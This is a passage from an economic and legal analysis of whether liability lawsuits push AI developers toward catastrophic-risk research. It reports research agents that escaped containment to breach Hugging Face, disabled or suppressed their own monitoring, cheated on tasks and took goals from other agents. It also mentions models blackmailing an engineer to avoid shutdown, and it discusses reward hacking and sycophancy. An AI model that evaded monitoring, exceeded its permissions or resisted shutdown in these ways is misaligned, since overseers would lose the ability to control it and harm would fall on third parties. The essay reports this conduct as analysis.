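If the expected penalty for breaking a safety pledge exceeds the goodwill from making it, a firm will generally make and keep the pledge only when doing so costs less than the goodwill is worth. Otherwise it will stay silent. Deception suits can therefore lead firms to fund inexpensive research, or research that impresses people, but not a large programme whose benefits go mostly to strangers. Silence also makes firms harder to hold accountable. OpenAI allegedly failed to honor its 2023 pledge, but the pledge still gave employees, journalists and now attorneys general a number to hold the company to.

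A firm can also replace a numerical promise with a vague one. If it says that it takes safety seriously, it earns some goodwill, and the statement is very hard to prove false. S.B. 53 requires a safety plan, so a firm cannot stay completely silent, but the plan does not have to be ambitious.

So far OpenAI has kept speaking publicly about safety. Two days after California sued, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a detailed account of its safeguards. The company said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It did not say that its test environments were impossible to breach. A state could check the 35-second claim, so OpenAI was evidently willing to be specific about what it already does, which is less risky than promising a share of future computing power.

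### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described most of its changes in two posts in August and the paper in November. The table sorts the main ones by purpose.

| Purpose | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Containment | Stronger isolation of test environments and tighter limits on internet access; a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned training run on hold as of August |
| Monitoring | Automated checks on all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools; alerts that staff must resolve within 30 minutes or else pause the activity |
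| Disclosure | A technical report; a running public page on incidents that affect others; a process for employees to propose incidents for publication |
| Alignment research | Training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their permissions on long tasks |

These changes took substantial resources. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though neither August post includes a figure for the alignment work.

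Only part of this work is catastrophic-risk research. Better isolation can stop an agent from leaving its environment without making it more likely to follow instructions, so it could remove the small warning incidents while the underlying problem remained, as Weil feared. Monitoring is more useful for research because it shows when models misbehave. The alignment work addresses the cause most directly, but much of it targets the specific behavior that led to this attack. OpenAI says it also wants general methods, since future incidents may look different.

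The lawsuits probably didn't cause most of these changes. OpenAI says it paused some of its research activity immediately after the incident. It announced the training pause and the new monitoring on 18 August, more than a month before the first suit over the attack. It cited the attack and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI would have had reason to act even if nobody could sue it, because the agents had also taken control of part of its own research systems.

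The timing does not rule out legal pressure. A company can expect a lawsuit before one is filed, and the 15 states had already demanded an end to the testing two weeks before the August announcement. But a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, also had an immediate technical cause. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The suits may have made OpenAI more thorough or kept safety higher on its agenda, but the attack explains the first changes better than the suits do.

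Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Meta would be more informative than examining OpenAI's timeline. If the other two companies made similar changes after their own incidents while facing much less legal pressure, the suits against OpenAI were probably not decisive. If they changed much less, it would be more likely that legal pressure influenced OpenAI, although their incidents may also have been less serious.

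Legal pressure had its clearest effect on disclosure. California says the figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI's disclosures to the attorney general's office, which had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena. The public might otherwise have known of only 27. But California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. The investigation may have forced OpenAI to disclose the number of incidents while making it more guarded about everything else.

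### Safety findings as evidence

A company that investigates an AI failure can create evidence against itself. California cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Boone reports that the state also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Outside researchers need findings like these, but a claimant can use them to help show that OpenAI knew about a danger and carried on.

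One of OpenAI's own findings about the July attack shows the problem. The company ran its current monitoring system on records of the attack and concluded that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This finding is valuable because it suggests that reading a model's written reasoning can catch a loss of control in time. It also suggests that a precaution was available that OpenAI had not applied to these tests, which is what a claimant tries to prove under Learned Hand's formula. American courts generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, but this protection often does not cover the investigation that led to them.

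Cybersecurity offers a warning about how firms respond to the risk of lawsuits. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. They studied legal privilege, which lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. A related rule protects material that the company's side prepares for a lawsuit. To get these protections, companies that suffer a breach often have a lawyer hire and direct the investigators.

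The interviews suggested that this makes the investigations less useful for preventing further breaches. Fearing a lawsuit over the breach, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the company's staff and restricted who could see the findings. Some asked for no written report, so that a court could not order the company to hand one over.

The same habits could do more damage in AI. Investigators of a typical data breach find a weakness that experts already know how to fix, but investigating a loss of control means working out why the model acted as it did, which is itself alignment research. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the attack, including cheating on tasks and adopting goals from other agents. If a lawyer had told the investigators to write nothing down, other developers might have learned none of this. Liability would then be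 suppressing catastrophic-risk research, as in the stronger half of premise 3, rather than just failing to fund it.

OpenAI's publications show some caution, but the evidence is weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the company's technical report corporate and short on new detail, and noted that it quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. A separate report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, quoted much more. But OpenAI's blog post of the same day included extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages. The company also published its October and November findings after 15 state attorneys general warned it of possible legal violations. Lawsuits have not stopped it from publishing, though nobody outside the company can tell what it decided not to investigate.

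One remedy is to make reporting compulsory. Lawyers could then no longer advise a developer to stay silent about an incident, and honest developers would not be at a disadvantage against secretive ones. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modelled on American rules for cyber incidents at listed companies. For other incidents, they want a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for aviation, along with clearer liability rules so that companies are less afraid to use it. OpenAI complains of being singled out, so it also has a reason to support common rules. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asked governments for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability.

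Mandatory reporting removes the choice only for incidents the law covers. Under S.B. 53's definition, a developer might not have to report a loss of control that injured nobody, and those are the incidents most worth studying before a disaster. A developer also cannot report what it never looked for, and a duty to report could discourage investigation if each new finding creates another legal obligation. Mandatory reporting would work better if developers also had a duty to monitor and investigate, and if the resulting analysis had some protection. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods proposed a similar bargain for data breaches, in which companies would have to provide specific forensic findings but would no longer need to put a lawyer in charge of the investigation to keep other material confidential.

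### How far the episode refutes premise 1

Liability pressure extends beyond the products that AI firms sell. A research model attacked a company that had not contracted to use it, and states responded with suits that could make OpenAI pay money, give up profits and lose control over its own testing. These suits are evidence against the view that the law ignores loss of control until a catastrophe happens.

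But the attack fits the part of premise 1 about attributable harms well, because there were server records, a known victim and a developer that admitted responsibility. If California is right about the 80 incidents, losses of control during testing are not rare. They have started to resemble the frequent, limited harms that lawsuits handle best, although their causes could also produce something much worse.

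The suits are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are all against one company and their main evidence on loss of control is the same attack. No court had ruled on California's claims by early December 2026. Unless courts start to award extra damages for the disaster that nearly happened, penalties will depend on the number of violations rather than on how bad that disaster would have been.

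None of the main obstacles to suing over a catastrophe arose here. OpenAI can afford to pay for the exposure of five datasets, the courts are open, and nobody has to trace the damage through a dozen countries. The episode shows that developers can be held liable for near misses, which gives them a reason to prevent catastrophes that begin with visible failures. Liability gives them much less reason to study a system that behaves well in every test and first fails when it can do enormous harm. How far premise 1 holds depends largely on how many catastrophes would follow an earlier failure that someone could sue over.

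## What firms change when they are held liable

Premise 2 is that safety effort follows legal pressure. Even where courts can hold a firm liable for a harm, the threat of a lawsuit helps research only if it changes what the firm's engineers study. AI firms have often changed their products soon after a complaint, mostly by adding filters and rules about who may use the products. The better evidence on research comes from older industries, where economists can study decades of lawsuits.

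### ChatGPT's blocked names

In March 2023 ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower in the case, and he threatened to sue. OpenAI settled with him out of court, according to *3rd December 2024*, a software blog post by Willison (2024). The company also filtered his name, so that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of writing it.

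In late 2024, users noticed that other names had the same effect. 404 Media, a technology news site, got the error by typing the name of law professor Jonathan Turley or Jonathan Zittrain anywhere in a prompt. Turley had written that ChatGPT defamed him. According to TechSpot, it had linked him to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. Willison says many of the people on the list had complained of defamation.

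OpenAI's motive is disputed. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called the usual explanation speculation. The reporter Benj Edwards replied in the comments that the filter dated from April 2023, after the settlement with Hood, and was meant to stop ChatGPT from inventing claims about people. If Edwards is right, this is the clearest example of a threatened lawsuit changing an AI product. OpenAI had little business to lose from the people defamed, and a general wish for accuracy would not explain why it blocked only a handful of names instead of protecting everyone ChatGPT might defame. Embarrassment might explain it, since some of these complaints made the news.

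The filter involved no research into why the model produces false claims about crimes. It blocked ChatGPT's true statements about Hood as well as its false ones, and presumably statements about anyone who shared his name. Willison adds that it applied only to the consumer app, so OpenAI's models could still output the names in other developers' products.

The filter was still a cost-effective legal precaution. Someone who has already complained about a false statement can show that the firm knew about it, which makes repeating it much harder to defend. Starbuck and Keene both rely on ignored warnings. Blocking a few names costs a firm almost nothing and prevents the legal claims with the strongest evidence of fault. Research that made the model more accurate about everyone would mostly benefit people who will never sue, and protecting them saves the firm nothing in court. Firms facing liability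 therefore have a reason to choose the cheapest way to reduce expected payments, even though it may do little to reduce harm.

### Limits on teenage users

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his family sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI then announced parental controls and said it was developing software to predict users' ages, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*.

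The sequence fits premise 2, but OpenAI was also under other pressures. The suit brought bad publicity as well as a possible damages award. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board with concerns about how its products interacted with children. Both were also reviewing the company's plan to become a more conventional for-profit business, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed out that this gave OpenAI a further reason to make changes. Their power to obstruct the restructuring may well have worried OpenAI more than a damages claim that could take years to resolve, and that power is not liability pressure.

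Character.AI took longer to adopt its strictest rule. The mother of the Florida teenager sued in October 2024, and the company announced extra protections for minors at about the same time. Only in October 2025 did it announce that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. By then other families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and senators had proposed banning them for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The first suit may have started the process, but the year's delay suggests that it was not enough by itself to bring about the ban.

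Parental controls and age limits are product rules that determine who uses a chatbot and under what supervision, without changing the model's behavior. Age prediction takes some technical work, but it doesn't address why a chatbot might encourage a suicidal user. OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it said it had retrained its model, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress. The retraining was applied research on model behavior, and it had the same possible causes as the parental controls.

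OpenAI's quick response to Italy's temporary ban in 2023 has fewer other possible explanations. But a firm that responds quickly to losing a national market may still respond slowly to the prospect of paying damages.

None of these sequences shows what the company would have done if nobody could sue. To find out, researchers need to compare many firms, some under more legal pressure than others.

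### Liability costs and research budgets

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring each firm's legal exposure by its spending on liability insurance. At the sample average, liability costs raised R&D intensity (research spending relative to sales) by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research would have spent 4.6%.

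Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. Liability makes a safer design more valuable, but it also makes any new product riskier to sell. The second effect can outweigh the first when expected damages are large enough. Liability was also more strongly linked to research on products than on manufacturing processes, probably because courts had become more willing to find fault with a product's design.

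This finding comes from comparing firms at one point in time, so it is weak evidence that liability causes firms to do more research. A firm working with hazardous technology might both pay more for insurance and need more research for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. The 15% figure also covers all research, so a firm could spend the extra money on making a product cheaper rather than safer.

In a 2017 study, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examined American states that had made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice. Medical device patenting then fell significantly in those states compared with states that kept their rules. Doctors who were less worried about lawsuits presumably had less reason to pay for devices that reduced the risk of injury, so inventors had less reason to develop them.

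### Medical device firms in court

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) is the most detailed study of firms already facing lawsuits. It covers 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. For each firm and type of device, it compares major product liability cases with the firm's patents and its applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices.

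While a case was active, the defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new device of the type in dispute. Competitors selling the same type of device also submitted fewer, but their decline was half as large. Neither group cut back on other types of device. The defendants' applications returned to their earlier rate in about the second year after the case ended.

Patenting did not slow. To identify safety research, Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of about 114,000 patents for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure", and found them in 6.58%. During litigation, firms filed more of these patents in the disputed fields, and the patents made up a larger share of their research. The number and the share both fell back once the cases ended. Devices that firms introduced during or after litigation had fewer reported problems, and a smaller share of the reports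 involved death or injury. Nobody knew how often patients used each device, so these figures only suggest that the devices were safer.

The best evidence that lawsuits can redirect research as well as precautions comes from medical devices, where lawsuits were associated with a fall in new products. Lawyers do not choose defendants at random, so this association alone does not show that the lawsuits caused the fall. A 2008 Supreme Court ruling helped researchers test this, because it protected devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state-law claims. Suits over those devices became less common, and the remaining suits were no longer associated with fewer new products.

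Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected 5.8 million reports of medical device problems in a database that it never showed the public. Unlike published reports, these hidden reports did not make a lawsuit more likely. Claimants' lawyers search public records for cases, so an AI developer that publishes its incidents can reasonably expect more lawsuits than one that does not.

Firms may also have delayed safer products because of the litigation. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that a redesign could help claimants argue that the original was defective. Applications stayed low throughout a case, whether it lasted three years or ten, which fits this explanation better than a shortage of engineering time. OpenAI, by contrast, announced new controls within weeks of the Raine suit. A software company can change its product for every user at once, and each week of delay may create new claimants.

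The findings on patents probably overstate what liability would do for alignment research. A patent lets the inventor stop competitors from using an idea or charge them for it, which removes much of the spillover problem. AI firms seldom patent alignment research, and a method for detecting deception is most useful if every developer adopts it. The device makers also knew what to fix, because patients were already suing over it. Their extra safety research ended when the lawsuits did, whereas research on systems that do not yet exist would need steady funding for years before anyone could sue.

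### Research driven by buyers

A scandal can prompt safety research even when the law stays the same. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for controlling radiation with other patents on the same kinds of scanner before and after the news. Patents for controlling radiation more than doubled relative to the others.

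Some of the new technology was simple, such as alerts that warned staff about high doses. But manufacturers also revived a long-neglected way of reconstructing images, which allowed much lower doses but was slower and reduced image quality. Firms with no connection to the accidents also developed safer technology. Hospitals used high-radiation scans less and became more likely to upgrade their CT scanners, so manufacturers could expect to sell the safer machines.

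Liability may have contributed, because a hospital that overdoses a patient can be sued and would pay more for a scanner that prevents it. But no change in liability rules prompted the research, and buyers' fear appears to have been enough to motivate it. This makes it harder to credit lawsuits for the changes at OpenAI and Character.AI, because parents heard a frightening story at about the same time as the legal claim, and their fear could also explain the changes.

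The radiation scare is a more hopeful precedent for catastrophic-risk research than the device lawsuits, because the manufacturers did fundamental work as well as quick fixes. A similar scare about AI agents could make business customers demand systems that stay within their instructions. They would be less likely to demand protection for strangers. Radiation affects a hospital's own patients, whereas the people harmed by a bank's AI supplier may have no connection to the bank's customers.

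In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubted that liability adds much to the safety of widely sold products, because customers abandon dangerous ones and regulators set standards. They noted little evidence that liability had improved safety in the industries researchers had studied, including small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines. They also estimated that each dollar a claimant receives comes with roughly another dollar in legal and administrative costs.

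Their argument is weaker where customers know little about a danger, and lawsuits are one way they learn about it. It does not apply to harms suffered by people who are not customers. Trout likewise expects the market to reinforce liability mainly for product accidents. Among AI harms, the law should therefore make the least difference to false answers that annoy paying users and the most to defamation, where OpenAI's visible response was to block a list of names. If so, much of the work that AI firms do on accuracy would continue without any lawsuits and should not be attributed to liability.

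### When a supplier leaves the market

Heavy liability can also end innovation at firms other than the defendant. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials and could afford to pay. Other suppliers feared similar lawsuits, and many stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

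Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other medical devices, even excluding the two types of implant at the centre of the lawsuits. The material suppliers' own patenting did not change noticeably, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability for implants in 1998, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

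Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply a general-purpose technology to many small ones. A developer that feared suits over medical advice could forbid medical uses of its model and keep offering it for everything else. Its legal risk would fall, but it would have learned nothing about making the model safer, and start-ups that depended on the model for medical uses would have to stop. A developer can't escape the risk of losing control of its own model this way, because that risk comes from having the model at all.

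### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell's model predicts that a firm takes too little care when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. A Texas law passed in June 2001 provided a good test by requiring oil and gas drillers to post a bond or arrange similar cover for environmental damage. The rule took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to measure the requirement's effects.

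The share of firms leaving the industry in the first year was about 5 to 7 percentage points higher than usual. The table shows Boomhower's estimates, by firm size, of the share that left among firms already producing before 1997.

| Size of firm | Left in the year before the requirement | Left in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
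| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Environmental damage fell as well. Departing firms left 65% fewer "orphan" wells, which have no owner to seal them, for each lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% relative to drilling activity, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison to account for industry-wide changes.

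The improvement came partly from better practice and partly from careless firms leaving. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records tended to leave, while violations by large drillers barely changed. Large drillers could already pay for the damage they did, so the new rule gave them little extra reason to take care.

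This is stronger evidence for premise 2 than any available about AI firms, because the change in legal pressure came first and other causes are easier to rule out. It also supports the idea that the largest AI companies need no such requirement for losses they can afford. For a trillion-dollar loss, however, every AI developer is in the position of a small driller. The comparison is less useful for the remedy, because drillers already knew how to seal a well and prevent most blowouts. The law made them use existing precautions or leave, and nothing in the study suggests that it led to new research.

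Firms that expect liability may also reorganise to avoid it. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to substances that cause disease years later. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A small company can pay out its profits each year and have little left when the victims fall ill. The number of small companies is an indirect measure of this, though, and large firms have other reasons to hand work to small ones.

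*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a more recent study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracked sales of oil and gas wells in four states. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have a proper seal than idle wells that had kept the same operator, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of the study. Wells sold to small firms did especially badly. Some of these firms may have been able to run old wells more cheaply, but sellers could also use them to avoid sealing costs of $20,000 to $180,000 a well.

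An AI company would find it harder to sell off its main source of danger, its most capable model, because that model is also its most valuable asset. It could more easily leave risky applications to small customers with few assets to lose in a lawsuit. OpenAI's name filter covered its own app but not products that others built on its models. That would fit this pattern, although OpenAI may have had purely technical reasons for the difference.

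### The Texas City refinery

A firm can respond to pressure by reducing the harms it counts and still be heading for a disaster. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, at the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) spent 2006 examining all five of the company's American refineries. It interviewed staff from the shop floor to senior management, surveyed the workforce and sent technical consultants to review each site.

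The panel distinguished *personal safety* from *process safety*. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means controlling dangerous materials and energy, for example by inspecting equipment, testing alarms and preventing leaks. A process safety failure can kill many people at once, including the refinery's neighbours.

BP had concentrated on personal safety and improved it significantly. Its managers took the falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave them what the panel called a "false sense of confidence". BP tolerated serious departures from safe practice at all five refineries, and it often failed to meet its own standards on time, including those for inspecting equipment and investigating near misses. Two other fatal accidents at Texas City in 2004 had been warnings.

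Liability and reporting rules could help to explain why BP had good figures on injuries and wanted to improve them. American employers bear much of the cost of ordinary workplace injuries through workers' compensation, which normally pays regardless of who was at fault, and federal rules require them to record serious injuries. A broken ankle therefore costs the employer money and appears in its statistics, while a corroded pipe that has not yet burst may do neither.

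They do much less to explain why BP treated those figures as evidence about explosions. Federal rules had required refineries to manage process hazards since 1992, so the law did not direct BP only toward slips and falls. BP could afford to compensate the victims of Texas City, so it was not judgment-proof. An explosion also destroys equipment and stops production whether or not anybody sues. BP had a strong financial reason to prevent one, but it misjudged how well it was doing so.

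The panel's own explanations are mostly about management. BP's leaders had not made process safety a core value, no senior executive in the refining business was responsible for it, and plant managers changed too often. The company focused on the short term and gave managers wide discretion without clear expectations. Head office also overloaded staff with too many programmes. The panel lacked the evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety to save costs.

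The panel's charter did not allow it to assign blame, and the panel did not assess whether BP had complied with the law, so its report gives no basis for estimating liability's share as a percentage. The share is probably small. If BP had owed nothing for ordinary injuries, its managers might have given them less attention, but the report gives no reason to think they would have given process safety more.

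An AI firm could make a mistake similar to BP's if it treated a decline in false answers, or in complaints about them, as evidence that its systems would remain under control. The two cases differ in two ways. The BP panel could recommend established engineering practices, which AI developers still lack for more capable systems. Also, slipping on a wet floor has little in common with an explosion, while a false answer and an attempt to evade control can come from the same model and perhaps from the same flaw in its training. Figures on product harms may therefore be a better indicator of catastrophic risk in AI than injury rates were at BP.

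AI developers also test separately for catastrophic risks, so they are less likely to rely on product figures alone. BP's record suggests that such tests may not be enough. All five refineries had active programmes for analysing process hazards, yet the panel found that the company did not identify those hazards adequately.

### Precautions and research

The Texas drilling law shows that legal pressure can make firms more careful, at least when they know which precautions to take. The medical device studies suggest that firms under such pressure do more research when the danger is already hurting people, engineers can see how to reduce it, and the firm can profit from the result. Product harms from AI often meet the first two conditions, but research on controlling systems that nobody has built yet seldom meets any of the three.

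For AI firms, premise 2 is plausible but unproven. Their legal exposure grew alongside press coverage, political attention and competition for customers, and no study has separated the effects of these pressures. Of the changes firms made, the name filter has the strongest evidence of a legal cause, and it required the least research.

If AI firms answer lawsuits mainly with filters, age limits and warnings, they need engineers and lawyers for a few weeks or months, but few of the people or computers that alignment research depends on. Liability could then push firms quite strongly toward preventing product harms without taking much away from catastrophic-risk research. But retraining a model uses some of the same researchers and computing power as alignment research. OpenAI's work on users in distress suggests that suits over suicide may lead to more retraining than defamation claims have.

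## Whether work on product harms displaces or helps catastrophic-risk research

Retraining a chatbot after a lawsuit can take researchers and computing power from a firm's alignment team, but the firm can also learn something from it about controlling a model's behavior. Premise 3 is that such work does little for catastrophic-risk research (the weaker claim) or takes resources away from it (the stronger claim).

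### Two tasks and one reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard economic model of this problem. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

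In the model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure and reward only one. The agent still does some of the other task, because many people like their work up to a point. To apply this to AI, we can treat the courts as the employer and the firm as the agent. The rewarded task is then preventing product harms, and the other is catastrophic-risk research, which a firm may do to some extent out of conviction or to protect itself.

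Whether work on product harms displaces or helps catastrophic-risk research depends on how doing more of one changes the cost of doing a little more of the other, which Holmstrom and Milgrom write as C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the two tasks compete for the same effort, and a higher reward for one reduces the other. If it is zero, rewarding one doesn't change the other. If it is negative, doing more of one makes the other cheaper, so a higher reward for one increases both.

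For a small numerical case, let p be the firm's product-harm work and r its catastrophic-risk research. Suppose one more unit of each costs, in millions of dollars:

- Product-harm work: p + kr
- Catastrophic-risk research: r + kp

Here k corresponds to C₁₂. The firm adds units of product-harm work and catastrophic-risk research until the next unit of each costs as much as it is worth to the firm. At first, a unit of either is worth $12 million. Lawsuits then raise the value of a unit of product-harm work to $15 million but leave the value of research unchanged.

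| How the tasks interact | k | Product-harm work | Catastrophic-risk research |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for the same effort | ½ | Rises from 8 units to 12 | Falls from 8 units to 6 |
| Their costs are separate | 0 | Rises from 12 units to 15 | Stays at 12 units |
| Each makes the other cheaper | −½ | Rises from 24 units to 28 | Rises from 24 units to 26 |

The first row shows crowding out. The extra product-harm work adds $2 million to the cost of each unit of research, so the firm does two fewer units. In the last row, the extra work lowers that cost by $2 million, and the firm does two more units.

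Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if an hour on a measured task is a perfect substitute for an hour on an unmeasured one, any reward for the measured task leads the agent to abandon the other. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, since a builder rewarded this way would hurry and neglect the details.

One remedy is to reward the measured task less. For AI that would mean weaker liability for product harms, which would hurt the people whom chatbots injure or defame. Another is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI firm could give its alignment team its own staff and a reserved share of computing power. OpenAI promised something similar in 2023 but disbanded the team within a year, so such an arrangement protects research only while managers keep to it.

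### What is scarce in an AI laboratory

An AI company can hire more people, so whether work on product harms competes with catastrophic-risk research depends on which resources the company can't quickly increase. Money is probably not the main constraint for the largest developers.

Researchers who understand how to train large models are harder to find, and both retraining and alignment research need them. Both also need a lot of computing power, but a firm could take that from training more capable models, which presumably uses far more.

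Work on product harms is most likely to displace catastrophic-risk research by taking up executives' attention and testing time before release. Hiring more staff doesn't give a chief executive more hours, and one facing dozens of lawsuits over teenage users has less time for a danger that nobody has sued over. If the release date is fixed, an extra week of testing for harmful medical advice may leave one week less to test for deception. A firm could delay the release, but it would risk losing business to competitors.

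It is unclear whether lawsuits enlarge safety budgets or only shift money within them, because AI firms don't publish accounts that would show this. The medical device makers that Galasso and Luo studied launched fewer new products during litigation but did not cut back on patenting. If AI firms respond in the same way, they would launch fewer products, and alignment research might lose little.

Trout lists large upfront costs among the reasons AI firms do too little safety research. But once a lawsuit has led a firm to pay to develop a training method, its alignment team can use the method at little extra cost. That would put the firm in the last row of the table, provided that methods developed for product harms also work against deception and loss of control.

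### Flattery as an alignment problem

Many people in the field think that work on product harms helps catastrophic-risk research, because the same flaw in training causes both kinds of harm. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to like agreement, so a model learns to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), classifies sycophancy as a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. A coding agent that passes a test by tampering with it does much the same thing.

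On this view, a firm that can't stop its model from flattering users has not solved alignment. Flattery is a mild, common form of the failure researchers fear in more capable systems, and a popular chatbot produces more examples than any experiment could. The lawsuits accusing ChatGPT of feeding users' delusions would then give OpenAI a financial reason to work on alignment.

Flattery could also directly weaken control over AI agents. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many proposed safeguards rely on people to correct a model. If each correction also teaches the model to agree with whoever corrects it, more oversight could make the problem worse.

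The direct evidence on flattery is narrower than this argument. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) split the usual single training score into five, so that a model could learn separately to resist pressure and to pay attention to evidence. All five models they trained became less sycophantic. The training also reduced a kind of flattery it hadn't covered, by up to 17 percentage points. This result is useful, but two kinds of flattery are much more alike than flattery and deception by an agent.

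### When better behavior carries over

The strongest evidence of wider transfer comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations about health and rewarded the model for good behavior in them, such as admitting uncertainty. They then compared this model with one that had the same amount of training but none of these conversations.

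Training on the health conversations improved the model's results on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, as was one decline. On coding problems with no honest solution, the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66. Another model, trained on similar conversations in twelve fields, improved on 44 of 53 tests.

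These results suggest that retraining a model after a lawsuit over bad medical advice could also make it cheat and deceive less. Developers may already be getting some of this benefit from training they do for commercial reasons. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that OpenAI uses health data throughout training to serve hundreds of millions of users, and that models trained on a lot of it do especially well on alignment tests.

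The study is limited as evidence about lawsuits because the researchers rewarded traits they had chosen from the alignment literature, including honesty and openness to correction. A firm that only wanted fewer lawsuits could train its model to refuse medical questions or add a warning to every answer, and nothing in the study suggests that this would make the model less deceptive. A score of 0.40 also means that a lot of cheating remained.

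Anthropic's experience shows that safety training can fail to transfer to new settings, and that a small change can sometimes fix this. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the behavior of the Claude 4 models mostly to gaps in their safety training. Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behavior had consisted of ordinary chats, which was enough for chatbots but did not carry over to agents that use tools.

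Two of the remedies were surprisingly close to product work. In one, the researchers trained a model on chats in which it advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This cut the rate of blackmail and similar acts to about zero, although the model never acted as an agent in the training. In the other, they added descriptions of software tools to existing chats about harmful requests. The tools were useless in those chats, yet the training now substantially reduced misbehavior by agents. Anthropic had already paid for the chats, so it could extend them to agents cheaply, as in the last row of the table.

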